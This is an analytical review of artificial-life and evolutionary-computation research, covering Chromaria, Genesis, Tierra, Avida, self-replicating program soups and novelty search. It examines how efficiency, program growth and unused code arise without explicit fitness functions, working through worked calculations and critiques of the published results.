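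Variety can also continue under a pass mark in other settings. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied a pass mark to mazes and the agents that travel through them, and a single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes.

### What still favours efficiency above the pass mark

Suppose one creature in Chromaria plants after 30 steps and another after 190. Both pass, and both reproduce when their turn comes. If their offspring pass equally often, the quicker creature has no advantage, and its trait spreads only by chance. Creatures aren't penalised for having a large neural network as their controller either. The argument that nothing favours efficiency therefore seems to hold for speed and controller size.

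Chromaria selects for reliability, meaning how often a parent's offspring plant successfully, even though Soros and colleagues describe explicit competition as intentionally absent. The queue has room for only 100 parents, and each successful newcomer pushes out the oldest. If 40 per cent of all offspring plant successfully, replacing the whole queue takes about 250 attempts, so a typical parent gets two and a half turns to reproduce. A parent with that success rate leaves one successful offspring on average, while one with a 60 per cent success rate leaves one and a half. Reliability therefore spreads without being scored, because unreliable lines lose their places in the queue.

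This probably explains why planting success doubled. It also explains why harmful mutations accumulate in every line when the pass mark is removed. Every offspring then enters the queue, so each parent in a full queue has one turn and leaves exactly one offspring, and no line can displace another.

Efficiency can matter indirectly when it makes passing more reliable. Suppose a mutation changes the time a creature needs by −20, 0 or +20 steps with equal probability. A parent that needs 190 steps passes, but a third of its offspring need 210 and fail. A parent that needs 180 loses none in the next generation, because even its slowest offspring need only 200 steps and pass. Selection therefore favours a safety margin about as wide as the usual effect of a mutation, plus a little more to protect grandchildren. Beyond that margin, a creature that needs 100 steps does no better than one that needs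 150.

The pressure would continue much further if a faster creature could reproduce again sooner. Chromaria's queue prevents this, but in worlds of self-copying programs such as Tierra, a program that finishes early can start its next copy immediately. A pass mark that rises as the population improves would also prolong the pressure, because creatures that once passed easily could later fail.

### A moving pass mark in Genesis

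Genesis, the platform for evolution without a fitness function, has such a moving mark. Sharma gives the metabolic cost of a genome *G* as

M(G) = α|G|^β + Σ γₖfₖ(G),

where |G| is the genome's length, α is 0.005, β is 1.5, and the sum adds charges for other features. The program rejects any offspring whose cost exceeds a threshold.

A second rule adjusts the severity of the constraints, λ, so that between 70 and 90 per cent of the population remains viable. It changes λ to λ + η(V_target − V), where *V* is the viable share and η is 0.01. The formula seems to have the wrong sign. Sharma states that λ measures the intensity of the constraints, so raising it when too few agents survive would make the constraints harsher. The rule stabilises the population only if a larger λ means looser constraints.

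If the rule works as Sharma intends, then when genomes come to use fewer resources and nearly all of them pass, the constraints tighten until some fail again. To the extent that genomes fail because they use too many resources, a genome survives by using fewer than others, not just few enough to meet a fixed limit. A pass mark that always fails 10 to 30 per cent of the population therefore keeps selecting for efficiency, even though the program has no explicit objective to minimise resource use.

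An archive has the opposite effect. It stores varied genotypes, thins out lineages that become dominant, and returns stored genotypes to the population when novelty runs low. So if an efficient variant spreads widely, the archive may reduce its numbers.

The companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), describes the first experiment in more detail. Each of the 12 runs had 512 agents on a grid and lasted 10,000 generations. Sharma began with a score for acquiring energy and reduced its weight to zero over the first 2,000 generations. Seven runs remained active afterwards, as measured by the number of genetic changes that persisted for 500 generations. Removing either the adjustable constraints or the archive raised the failure rate from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

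Sharma names three ways runs failed: metabolic overload, takeover by one lineage, and saturation with neutral drift. Judging by these names, genomes seem to have become too demanding to maintain, variety collapsed, or changes piled up without effect, but Sharma doesn't give the number of runs that failed in each way. In all seven successful runs, complexity levelled off at between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale, although evolution continued.

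Drift alone is unlikely to explain the persistence. In a drifting population of 512, only about one new mutation in 200 would still be present after 500 generations, whereas Sharma's threshold for an active run is a median of 10 per cent. The archive might explain part of it, though, because each genotype it returns brings back old mutations. Sharma also reports significantly better results than four comparison methods, including random search and novelty search. Random search is a weak comparison here because it draws every candidate afresh and so has no lineages in which a change could persist.

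Twelve runs also leave a wide margin of error. Both papers report a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion in a small sample, of 30.2 to 82.5 per cent, but for 7 successes in 12 attempts the formula gives about 32 to 81. The difference is minor, and the true success rate could still be anywhere from one in three to four in five. Both papers have the same single author and report the same 12 runs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

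The bigger problem is how Genesis selects survivors. In the first paper, Sharma writes that the program compares agents by Pareto dominance on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If two agents each gather 10 units of energy and are equally stable, but one uses 5 units and the other 6, the one that uses 5 dominates. This is a standard way to optimise for several objectives at once, and Sharma cites a textbook on the subject. The designer chose all three measures in advance, so they amount to a fixed objective with three parts, even though no single number combines them.

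In the companion paper, Sharma insists that no selection operator minimises metabolic cost and that this distinguishes Genesis from such optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier description. If the earlier description is accurate, any gain in efficiency or resources in Genesis is what its designer selected for, and the platform can't show what happens without a target.

The second experiment has a better control. Sharma tested whether agents would become more complex if they could change their own environment. Agents could release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, which used 0.05 energy units. In ten sham runs, agents used the same energy but the program didn't deposit the chemical. After 50,000 generations in each run, the average chemical level was 0.48 in the ten real runs and zero in the sham runs. The complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both groups,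 and their form didn't become more complex in either.

This null result counts against the idea that a changeable environment is enough to keep complexity rising, at least with that type of genome. However, one paper reports zero as the level of complexity and the other reports it as the rate of growth. If the level was zero, the agents expressed almost nothing that the chemical could have affected. Agents could also choose to idle at each step, and how often they did so would have been a direct measure of behavioural idleness, but neither paper reports it.

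Sharma then gave agents a different kind of genome, a small network that generates the controller, and protected new designs from immediate competition. In a later version with coevolving environments, the network grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. Sharma argues that this growth was useful, citing the larger agents' higher energy efficiency (1.21 against 1.02) and a run limited to 52 nodes that stagnated after 1,200 generations. All these results come from a single random seed, and the only structural mutations the paper describes add nodes, so some growth would be likely even without selection.

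Sharma also removed connections from the large network step by step. Performance stayed stable until 80 per cent of them were gone and collapsed at 90 per cent. Sharma takes this as a sign that the network's function was spread across its structure. But if the agent performed as well without four-fifths of its connections, most of them were either duplicates or idle.

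## Efficiency and growth among self-copying programs

Unlike Genesis, worlds of self-copying programs do not compare their agents. Whether the programs become efficient or grow depends largely on how their world allocates processor time and memory.

### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray's Tierra runs on a virtual computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) calls the computer's memory the soup, which usually has room for 60,000 instructions. He starts a run by placing in it a single 80-instruction ancestor that he wrote by hand. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of memory that long. A loop then copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. The finished copy gets its own virtual processor, and the parent starts on the next copy.

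The ancestor has 80 instructions, and 48 of them are no-operations, which have no effect when the processor reaches them. They aren't idle, because groups of four serve as markers, and a jump instruction leads to the nearest group with the complementary pattern. Without them the program couldn't locate its own ends or run its loop.

A program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run the code of any other. A routine called the slicer gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Another, the reaper, starts killing programs once they occupy about 80 per cent of the soup. Newborn programs join the bottom of a queue, programs that make errors move up it, and the reaper kills from the top. The system causes mutations by flipping bits at random, both across the soup and during copying.

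The programs start multiplying immediately, although nobody scores them. Ray reports that one ancestor has become roughly 375 programs by the time the system has executed about 400,000 instructions. The population then stops growing because it has reached the reaper's threshold. A fifth of the memory stays empty for the rest of the run, but only because the designer set the threshold at that level.

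### From 80 instructions to 22

Ray (1995), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, measured a program's efficiency by its length and by the processor cycles it needs to copy itself once. The ancestor needed 839 cycles for its first copy. The shortest program that evolved from it had 22 instructions and needed 146 cycles.

Most of that saving comes from having less to copy. The ancestor uses 10 cycles for each instruction and 39 for everything else, so a 22-instruction program that copied itself the same way would need about 259 cycles. The other 113 cycles saved come from better code.

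One improvement was loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. On each pass, the ancestor's loop copies one instruction, lowers a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero and jumps back to the start. Only the first two steps are needed for every instruction. If the loop performs them three times before it checks and jumps, copying three instructions takes eight steps instead of twelve. One evolved program with such a loop used 18 cycles to copy three instructions, or six for each. Three of those 18 cycles were part of a separate adaptation that doubled the program's share of processor time. Evolution in the soup thus produced programs that copied more efficiently and acquired more resources, although neither was a set target.

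The savings came fastest when mutation affected about one program in four per generation, and more slowly at lower rates. When mutation affected half or all of the programs, the community often died out.

In every run, the programs also eventually stopped getting shorter, however long Ray let the run continue. One run stopped at 22 instructions, others at 27 and 30. Since all the runs started from the same ancestor, the programs in the other runs had not reached the shortest possible form. Selection favours a shorter program only once mutation has produced one that works, and some designs have no small change that would produce one.

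Some programs became shorter by using other programs' code. Mutation in Tierra never inserts or deletes an instruction directly, but it can alter a marker so that a program measures its length wrongly. A single flipped bit in the ancestor makes the marker in front of its copying routine match the marker at the program's end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the routine. These offspring can't copy themselves alone, but they can run the copying routine of a complete program nearby. At the ancestor's rate of 10 cycles per instruction, leaving out 35 instructions saves 350 cycles per copy.

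These parasites do better than the ancestor until complete programs become scarce. The parasites then fail to find a copying routine, make errors and die, and the complete programs recover. Parasites can also protect longer programs from selection for shorter ones. Ray put programs of 20 different sizes together with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated the trial with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's.

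### How the allocation rule decides what happens to unused code

The slicer gives each program a slice of time proportional to *s*^*p*, where *s* is the program's size and *p* is a power the experimenter can set. At *p* = 0, all programs get equal slices. At *p* = 1, a program twice as long gets twice as much time, so each instruction gets the same amount whatever the program's length.

The following example is a calculation from Ray's figures, not a result that he reports. With the ancestor's method, a first copy takes 39 + 10*s* cycles, so the number of copies a program makes in a given time is proportional to

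*s*^*p* / (39 + 10*s*).

Suppose a mutant has 88 instructions, eight more than the ancestor, and the extra eight do nothing. It needs 919 cycles per copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. At *p* = 0 it gets the same time slice as the ancestor, so it copies about 9 per cent more slowly. At *p* = 1 its slice is 10 per cent longer, which slightly more than offsets the extra work.

| Power *p* | Copying speed with eight unused instructions | Length at which copying is fastest |
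|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% slower | As short as possible |
| 0.9 | 0.5% slower | 35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05% slower | 74 |
| 0.96 | 0.04% faster | 94 |
| 1 | 0.4% faster | No limit |
| 1.5 | 5.3% faster | No limit |

The last column is calculated from the size at which the expression is largest, *s* = 3.9*p*/(1 − *p*), and assumes that programs differ only in the amount of padding. The padding neither helps nor hurts at a power of about 0.956. Even at *p* = 1 its advantage is only 0.4 per cent, which in a population of 375 is close to the point where, by Kimura's fixation formula, chance outweighs selection. The same useless code can therefore be a serious handicap, nearly neutral or an advantage, depending on the power set in the operating system.

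A change that lowers the 39 or the 10 raises the copying speed at every value of *p*. Ray (1995) makes the same distinction in *Complex Structures*. He writes that selection always favours algorithms that need less processor time to make a copy, but whether it favours smaller programs depends on how the system allocates that time.

In his eight runs with a different instruction set, an ancestor of 82 instructions evolved into programs of between 23 and 43. The longer programs tended to have more thoroughly unrolled loops. A 43-instruction program needed 143 cycles per copy, or 3.33 per instruction, while a 24-instruction program needed 95, or 3.96 per instruction. With equal time slices, the shorter program makes three copies in the time the longer one makes two. With slices proportional to length, the longer program would copy about 19 per cent faster. Which program is more efficient therefore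 depends on how the soup allots processor time.

The calculation leaves out parasites and several effects of program length in Tierra. A longer program needs a larger free block for its offspring, and fewer long programs fit in the soup. This shortage of space doesn't necessarily harm the program that causes it, because the reaper makes room by killing whichever program is at the top of its queue. Longer programs also have more places where mutations can occur.

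Ray's competition trials suggest that small differences in copying speed matter less than the formula implies. He let programs of 79 instructions compete with longer ones, without mutation and in conditions that favoured small sizes. Sizes 79 and 80 settled into a stable cycle in which neither eliminated the other, and neither side had a visible advantage when size 79 competed with size 82 or the next few sizes. Size 79 first had a clear advantage against size 90, and it drove size 93 to extinction after about 6 million instructions. If all these programs copied in the ancestor's way and received equal slices, size 82 was nearly 4 per cent slower than size 79, size 90 about 12 per cent and size 93 about 14 per cent. Eight useless instructions might therefore survive for quite a while even under the rule that penalises them most.

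### When extra length costs almost nothing

Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, used the size-neutral setting. Programs 80 to 90 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within 1 or 2 million executed instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them. Further bursts of change followed, but no community moved to a smaller or much larger size range and stayed there.

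In these runs, programs grew without a target or a rule that clearly rewarded growth, but the runs don't show what the new instructions were for. By the formula above, padding of any length could make the ancestor at most 5 per cent faster at *p* = 1, and such a weak advantage would be more likely to produce gradual growth than a sudden jump. The jump suggests some change in how the programs copied themselves, though size alone can't confirm that.

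Copying errors eventually limit this growth. Two communities died after their dominant programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. One bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so the 80-instruction ancestor makes an error in roughly 3 to 8 per cent of its copies, while a program of 1,000 instructions averages 0.4 to 1 error per copy. Ray suspects that few of the genomes in the two dead communities could still copy themselves accurately and that they had "melted".

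Programs grew most when the allocation rule favoured growth. In most of these runs, program size rose steadily and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one it passed 23,000. If that soup held the usual 60,000 instructions, a program of that size and its unfinished copy would have filled more than three-quarters of it.

In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish asked whether larger programs are also more complex. He measured a program's complexity by how many programs of the same length behave in the same way. If 20 of a program's 100 instructions could be anything without changing its behaviour, its complexity is 80 instructions' worth of information.

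Standish found that at *p* = 1, programs quickly grow longer without becoming more complex, because they fill up with what he calls "junk". This growth adds only structural idleness. Eventually a single program occupies more than half of the memory, leaving no room for a copy, and the run ends. Ray, by contrast, found that program sizes under the same rule stayed in the hundreds for long periods.

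Standish then tried eleven powers from 0.9 to 1. The most complex programs appeared at 0.95 and 0.96, including one nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. In the calculation above, the best length at these powers is close to the ancestor's 80 instructions. A few spare instructions have almost no effect on copying speed near the best length, so one possible explanation is that they stayed long enough for later mutations to put them to use. Standish calls his experiment a small pilot study without a test of statistical significance, and complexity didn't keep rising even in his best run.

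### Pruning in Avida and in a test tube

Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, tested the pressure towards shortness separately from other pressures. They took programs that had evolved in an Avida world that rewarded many calculations and moved them to one that rewarded none, where every program received an equal share of processor time. The code for the calculations was now useless, and across 100 trials the programs shed much of it. Their average length and copying time both fell.

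In other trials, the researchers scaled each program's processor time to its length, which removed most of the disadvantage of being long. They started from a 20-instruction ancestor in three worlds, which rewarded 0, 10 and 78 calculations. Programs grew longer in the worlds with more rewards. As in the Avida runs with different copying-error rates, this growth depended on a fixed measure of success. The pruning in the first trials needed no such measure, only a limited supply of processor time, shared equally, and copying that takes longer for longer programs.

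The same thing happens with molecules. In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA from a virus multiply in a test tube containing the copying enzyme and raw materials. The virus normally needs its genes to infect a cell and build new virus particles, but in the tube the RNA only had to be copied, and shorter strands take less time to copy. According to Ofria and colleagues, who modelled their own trials on this work, the RNA became about seven times shorter. Selection had removed most of the virus's genes, which were idle capacity in the tube. The experimenters decided when copying stopped, because they kept moving samples into fresh solution, but they set no target length.

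The shortened RNA could no longer do what its ancestor did outside the test tube. A program in Tierra or Avida, or a molecule in a test tube, is efficient if it is copied efficiently in that environment. Anything that doesn't contribute to copying there is waste, even if it would be useful elsewhere.

### Copiers that arise from random code

Ray wrote his first self-copying program himself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without any program that could copy itself. Its main system, BFF, extends a minimal programming language called Brainfuck so that programs can overwrite themselves and each other. The soup starts as 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, the system joins random pairs of strings end to end, runs each joined pair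 as one program for a limited number of steps, and splits it back into two strings.

There is no fitness function, and at first most strings do little. Then a string appears that copies itself over its partner, the copies do the same to their partners, and they soon dominate the soup. Such takeovers occurred within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers obtained similar results with several other languages and with the instruction set of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. They never observed a takeover in SUBLEQ, a very simple language, perhaps because its shortest known copiers are much longer.

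The BFF soup puts less pressure on copiers to be efficient than Tierra does. A BFF program that finishes early must still wait for its next partner before copying again, so speed brings no extra copies as long as the program finishes within the time limit. Length is fixed at 64 bytes, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a copier is generally much shorter than that. The rest of the string can therefore stay useless without slowing anything down. The population can't grow either, because the number of strings is fixed and copiers spread only by replacing others.

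The 2024 paper claimed that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, not through random initial code or mutation. Two of the same researchers, with three colleagues, have since corrected this in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector that recognises an individual copier before it has spread. The detector runs a candidate through five rounds of copying beside random bytes and counts how much of the candidate persists. This let them compare the soup with simple random search.

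| How new programs arise | Average number of programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs run together in the soup | 5 million |
| Every byte drawn afresh, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Every byte drawn afresh, in the proportions that the soup writes before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Every byte drawn afresh, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
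| One byte in 100 mutated per round, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| One byte in 100 mutated per round, half of them instructions or the value 64 | 990,000 |

Random mutation can thus find copiers faster than the soup, but only if it draws its bytes from a suitable distribution. If all values are equally likely, it is far slower. Knierim and colleagues designed the best distribution with the solution in mind. The value 64 helps a program place its reading and writing positions one string apart, which makes an exact copy much easier. They describe random mutation with this distribution as about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but their averages imply a factor of about 53.

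The correction distinguishes finding a copier from spreading it. Under mutation alone, each string changes independently, so a copier remains a single string until a later mutation destroys it. Knierim and colleagues also ran the soup while blocking exchanges that combined previously separate pieces of code into larger ones beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. So a search can find a program capable of filling the soup and still leave that capacity unused if programs cannot write over one another.

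### Compact copiers and the memory they free

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used a soup of Z80 programs to study what happens to spare memory. Each of the 524,288 programs started as 32 random bytes, and pairs of programs ran together much as in BFF. The researchers added three pressures: tasks, a penalty for the time spent on them, and a division of the population into niches with different tasks. They did not reward compact copying code.

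The tasks are polynomials, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. Before two programs can interact, the system runs the first one on three inputs. If all three answers are right, the interaction goes ahead with a probability of up to 1; otherwise the probability is 0.3. Solving the task doesn't itself produce a copy, so a program that solves its task but can't copy itself gains nothing from the extra chances to interact.

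The first copiers to dominate, called Load–Push, write two bytes at a time through a long chain of instructions. They fill all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell because they overwrote programs that contained solutions. Later, a second type took over. It needs only a few bytes because it uses LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The number of solved tasks then rose above its earlier level.

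Over 100 runs, the compact copiers also took over without the tasks, but more slowly. The comparison is slightly uneven because, without tasks, every program interacted whenever it had a partner. If anything, more frequent interaction should have sped up the takeover, which makes the effect of the tasks more convincing.

Without tasks, the compact copiers won because they tolerate mutation better. They can't have won by saving memory, because every program has 32 bytes whether it uses them or not. The version tested uses four bytes, so a random change to one byte hits the copying code one time in eight, while in a Load–Push program it always does. After one, four and eight mutations, compact copiers still worked significantly more often than the long ones. The designers set the mutation rate, but compactness spread without being explicitly rewarded.

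That pressure can be very weak on its own. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, a third type of copier evolved, which uses a loop to copy one byte at a time. The tested version, which uses 11 bytes, consistently replaced the Load–Push programs when there were tasks, but without tasks it had still not fully replaced them after 10 million rounds.

A compact copier without a task has become more efficient, but up to 28 of its bytes are now unused. Tasks give those bytes a use. The researchers print examples of evolved programs, including some from a second system that copies the programs itself, so they don't need copying code.

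| Task | Unused bytes at the end of a self-copying program, out of 32 | Unused bytes at the end when the system does the copying |
|---|---|---|
| *n* + 1 | 23 | 29 |
| 2*n* | 20 | 26 |
| *n*² | 7 | 23 |
| *n*² + *n* | 7 | 24 |
| *n*³ | 5 | 13 |

These are single programs that the researchers chose as representative, so the exact numbers mean little. In both columns, though, harder tasks generally leave less memory idle. Easy tasks leave most of it idle, even though they are fixed objectives, because a program that has solved *n* + 1 gains nothing from more code. The spare bytes also do the program no harm, so selection doesn't remove them.

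The system penalises a program that passes the test for the time it takes, lowering its chance of interacting by *C* × *k*/512, where *k* is the average number of steps it used, 512 is the maximum and *C* sets the size of the penalty. At *C* = 0.3, a passing program that uses all 512 steps interacts with a probability of 0.7, and one that stops after 55 steps with a probability of about 0.97. At *C* = 0.7, the program that uses all 512 steps has a probability of 0.3, the same as if it had failed the test.

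Cicala and colleagues tried eight penalties from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs for each. The higher the penalty, the fewer steps the programs used (rank correlation −0.61 over the 800 runs). This reduction came mainly from a HALT instruction that ends the program as soon as it has produced the answer. Solutions emerged at the same rate regardless of the penalty.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved a branch that made them halt early in the test but go on to copy themselves when interacting with another program. The branch depends on register D, a part of the processor that stores the input during the test and is always zero during an interaction. The share of such programs rose weakly with the penalty (correlation 0.21). Other programs still ran unnecessary steps during the test. The example for 2*n* spends 46 of its 55 steps copying itself into a part of memory that the system discards afterwards.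 At *C* = 0.3, removing those 46 steps would raise its chance of interacting by less than three percentage points.

The designers added this time penalty themselves, and it applies only to programs that pass the test. Steps taken in a failed test, or while a program copies itself, are not penalised. The results therefore show that selection responds to a time penalty, but not that programs in such a soup would save time without one.

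Dividing the population into niches mattered most for the harder tasks. In the standard set-up, each of 32 niches has its own polynomial, and 5 per cent of the time a program's partner comes from anywhere in the population. Completely isolated niches solved nothing beyond linear tasks such as 2*n*, while a rate of 50 per cent was too high for the harder tasks. The researchers also gave the entire population, 32 times the size of one niche, a single task at a time. It solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all of them simple, and partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help. With the same computing budget, the single-task populations kept processors and memory as busy as the linked niches did, but far more of their search was idle.

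Copying code takes up capacity that could otherwise go to the tasks. When the system did the copying, programs solved quadratic tasks in more than 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60 per cent when they had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21 to 31 per cent with system copying and 4 to 7 per cent with self-copying. The system's exact copying also helped, since self-copying programs can damage their own solutions. The self-copying programs reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but that variety didn't make them better at the tasks.

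## Novelty search: rewarding what has not been seen before

A self-copying program that wastes processor time usually leaves fewer copies. Novelty search removes that penalty because the algorithm does the copying, regardless of a candidate's speed or size. A candidate's novelty score determines how many offspring it leaves, and measures how far its behaviour is from those already seen. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method with a robot in a maze in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their 2011 paper, *Abandoning Objectives*, added more maze tests and a two-legged walking robot.

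### How the score works

Before a run, the designer chooses a measure of behaviour, which in the maze is the robot's position when time runs out. The set of all possible positions is then the behaviour space. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. It lets each new network steer the robot and records where the robot ends.
2. It measures the distance from there to the final positions of the rest of the population and of the earlier robots stored in an archive.
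3. It averages the *k* smallest distances, which gives the novelty score.
4. It adds the behaviour to the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. It copies and mutates the networks with the highest scores and discards those with low scores.

The score is (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*, where *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 2 and five robots move along a corridor, ending at positions 0, 0, 1, 2 and 9.

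| Final position | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both robots) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 |

The robots at 0 never moved, and they have the lowest score. If a third robot also stays at 0, its two nearest neighbours are at distance 0, so it scores 0. Standing still is therefore rewarded only while it is rare. As long as the archive or the population contains two robots that stood still, a third will score lower than any robot that ends somewhere new.

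A position that scores well doesn't keep its high score either. Suppose the algorithm copies the robot at 9, its offspring end at 8, 9 and 10, and all the earlier positions are in the archive. Ending at 9 now scores 0.5, the same as standing still did at first. The most novel position between the two clusters is now 5, which scores 3 because its nearest neighbours are at 2 and 8.

Novelty search therefore discourages behavioural idleness, but a score based only on end positions doesn't reward using less energy. A robot that reaches position 9 on half the usual battery charge scores no higher for it. The designer could add the charge used to the behaviour measure, but the search would then reward unusually high use as well as unusually low use. If most robots use between 40 and 80 units, robots that use 5 or 200 would both score as more novel.

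A time limit can still create some pressure towards efficiency. Lehman and Stanley gave each robot 400 time steps and noted that it had to move efficiently to reach the goal. A slow robot can't end in a distant corner, so speed helps as long as it lets the robot reach new places. Once a robot gets to the corner in 390 steps, getting there in 250 adds nothing to its score, just as planting early brings no advantage in Chromaria.

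### The maze tests

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and lets mutation add nodes and connections. The robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. They ran NEAT with identical settings except for the score, which was the robot's straight-line closeness to the goal, its novelty, or a random number. A random score amounts to no selection, so it shows how far NEAT gets by drift.

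Lehman and Stanley built a medium maze and a hard one, both with dead ends that lead towards the goal. Each run had a population of 250 and lasted up to 250,000 trials. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal. In 2011, they also removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space.

| Test | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random score |
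|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average trials needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | Not reported |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, average trials in solved runs | Not reported | 35,109 | Not reported |
| Hard maze without two walls, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not run |

In the enclosed hard maze, scoring robots by closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Most robots scored this way ended up in and around the dead ends, whereas under novelty search their final positions spread fairly evenly over the maze. Contrary to the idle-capacity argument, the fixed objective left most of the search idle, and removing it put the trials to use.

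The same contrast appears outside mazes. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) describes a task in which robots had to share a resource. In that task, evolution towards a fitness score typically explored only a narrow region of the behaviour space, while every version of novelty search covered it more evenly.

However, the maze suits novelty search. Straight-line distance is a poor objective for a maze with dead ends near the goal. A designer who knew the layout could have scored robots by the length of the remaining path to the goal, which would have given the dead ends low scores. The behaviour measure was also well chosen, because the goal is a place and a search that spreads robots over all places will eventually reach it.

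### The walking robot

In the 2011 walking test, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and the trial ended early if it fell. The network's only inputs were two sensors that registered whether each foot was touching the ground. One version of NEAT scored distance from the start, while the other scored novelty, using the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second of the trial.

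Across 50 runs of each version, the best robots covered 4.04 metres on average under novelty search and 2.88 metres under the distance score. The best single result was 13.7 metres with novelty and 6.8 with distance. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 per cent of the distance runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the novelty score used the robot's whole path and the distance score used only its end point. Lehman and Stanley argue that they couldn't have added the path to the distance score without favouring a particular style of walking. That is a fair point, but part of novelty search's advantage could still come from the extra information.

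Robots walked farther under novelty search even though it did not directly reward distance, probably because the end points of earlier robots fill up the ground near the start. There are only so many ways to fall near the start, and a robot that gets farther than any before it always ends in a sparsely occupied area. Novelty search can therefore produce growth in one direction when all the other directions are crowded or closed.

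This growth needn't lead to refined performance. Lehman and Stanley say that once novelty search finds a solution, it has no bias towards improving it, and *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) makes the same criticism about rewards found during the search. Novelty search doesn't favour a robot that walks steadily to a familiar spot over one that staggers there if their positions at every second are the same. Lehman and Stanley cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze tests, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with a fitness score found more exact ones.

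### Deception and stepping stones

An objective is deceptive if improving the score leads a search away from the goal. Someone caught in a woven finger trap, for example, has to push their fingers together before they can get free, although pulling them apart looks like the direct way out. In the walking test, a robot that can't yet walk scores best by falling forward as far as possible. A robot that swings its legs may fall sooner and score worse, even though it is closer to walking.

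Leg-swinging is a stepping stone, an intermediate form that leads to a later one without resembling it or scoring as well. Novelty search can keep stepping stones without identifying them, because it keeps whatever differs from what came before, and some of that turns out to be useful. It doesn't discard candidates for scoring badly on the final task, though a particular stepping stone may still be lost.

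Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, take a second example from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by picking the ones they like. Users can start from pictures that others have published, and the site as a whole has no target. They have bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, mostly from ancestors that looked nothing like them. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often fail. When Woolley and Stanley made finished pictures the objective for the same algorithm, it couldn't reproduce them effectively.

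The Picbreeder comparison is uneven because users succeeded if they found any of a huge number of recognisable pictures, while the algorithm had to reproduce one chosen in advance. Finding a chosen picture is harder than finding any picture worth keeping, even without deception. The ancestry of the pictures is better evidence, since it shows that a search selecting only car-like pictures would have discarded the car's ancestors.

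Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the objective, won't solve in a reasonable time. Objectives therefore fail on deceptive problems by definition. Their further claim that ambitious goals are usually deceptive needs evidence, and experiments with two mazes and a walking robot can only illustrate it. The medium maze also shows that a misleading objective may merely slow the search, since all 40 runs with the distance score eventually solved it.

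### What happens once the space is full

An enclosed maze has a limited number of distinguishable places, and a long search will visit them all. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space. The next robot is then about equally likely to finish in any part of the maze.

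Reaching all parts of the maze equally often is useful because the algorithm cannot sample behaviours directly. It can only change networks, and random networks mostly run into the same few walls. Covering the maze evenly therefore requires a population of networks that can reach every part of it.

Uniform sampling nevertheless becomes wasteful as the space fills up. If a maze has 100 rooms and each trial ends in a random room, the first 50 rooms take about 69 trials on average, but the last 10 take about 293. Visiting every room takes about 519 trials, of which 419 end in a room that an earlier robot had reached, as does every trial after that.

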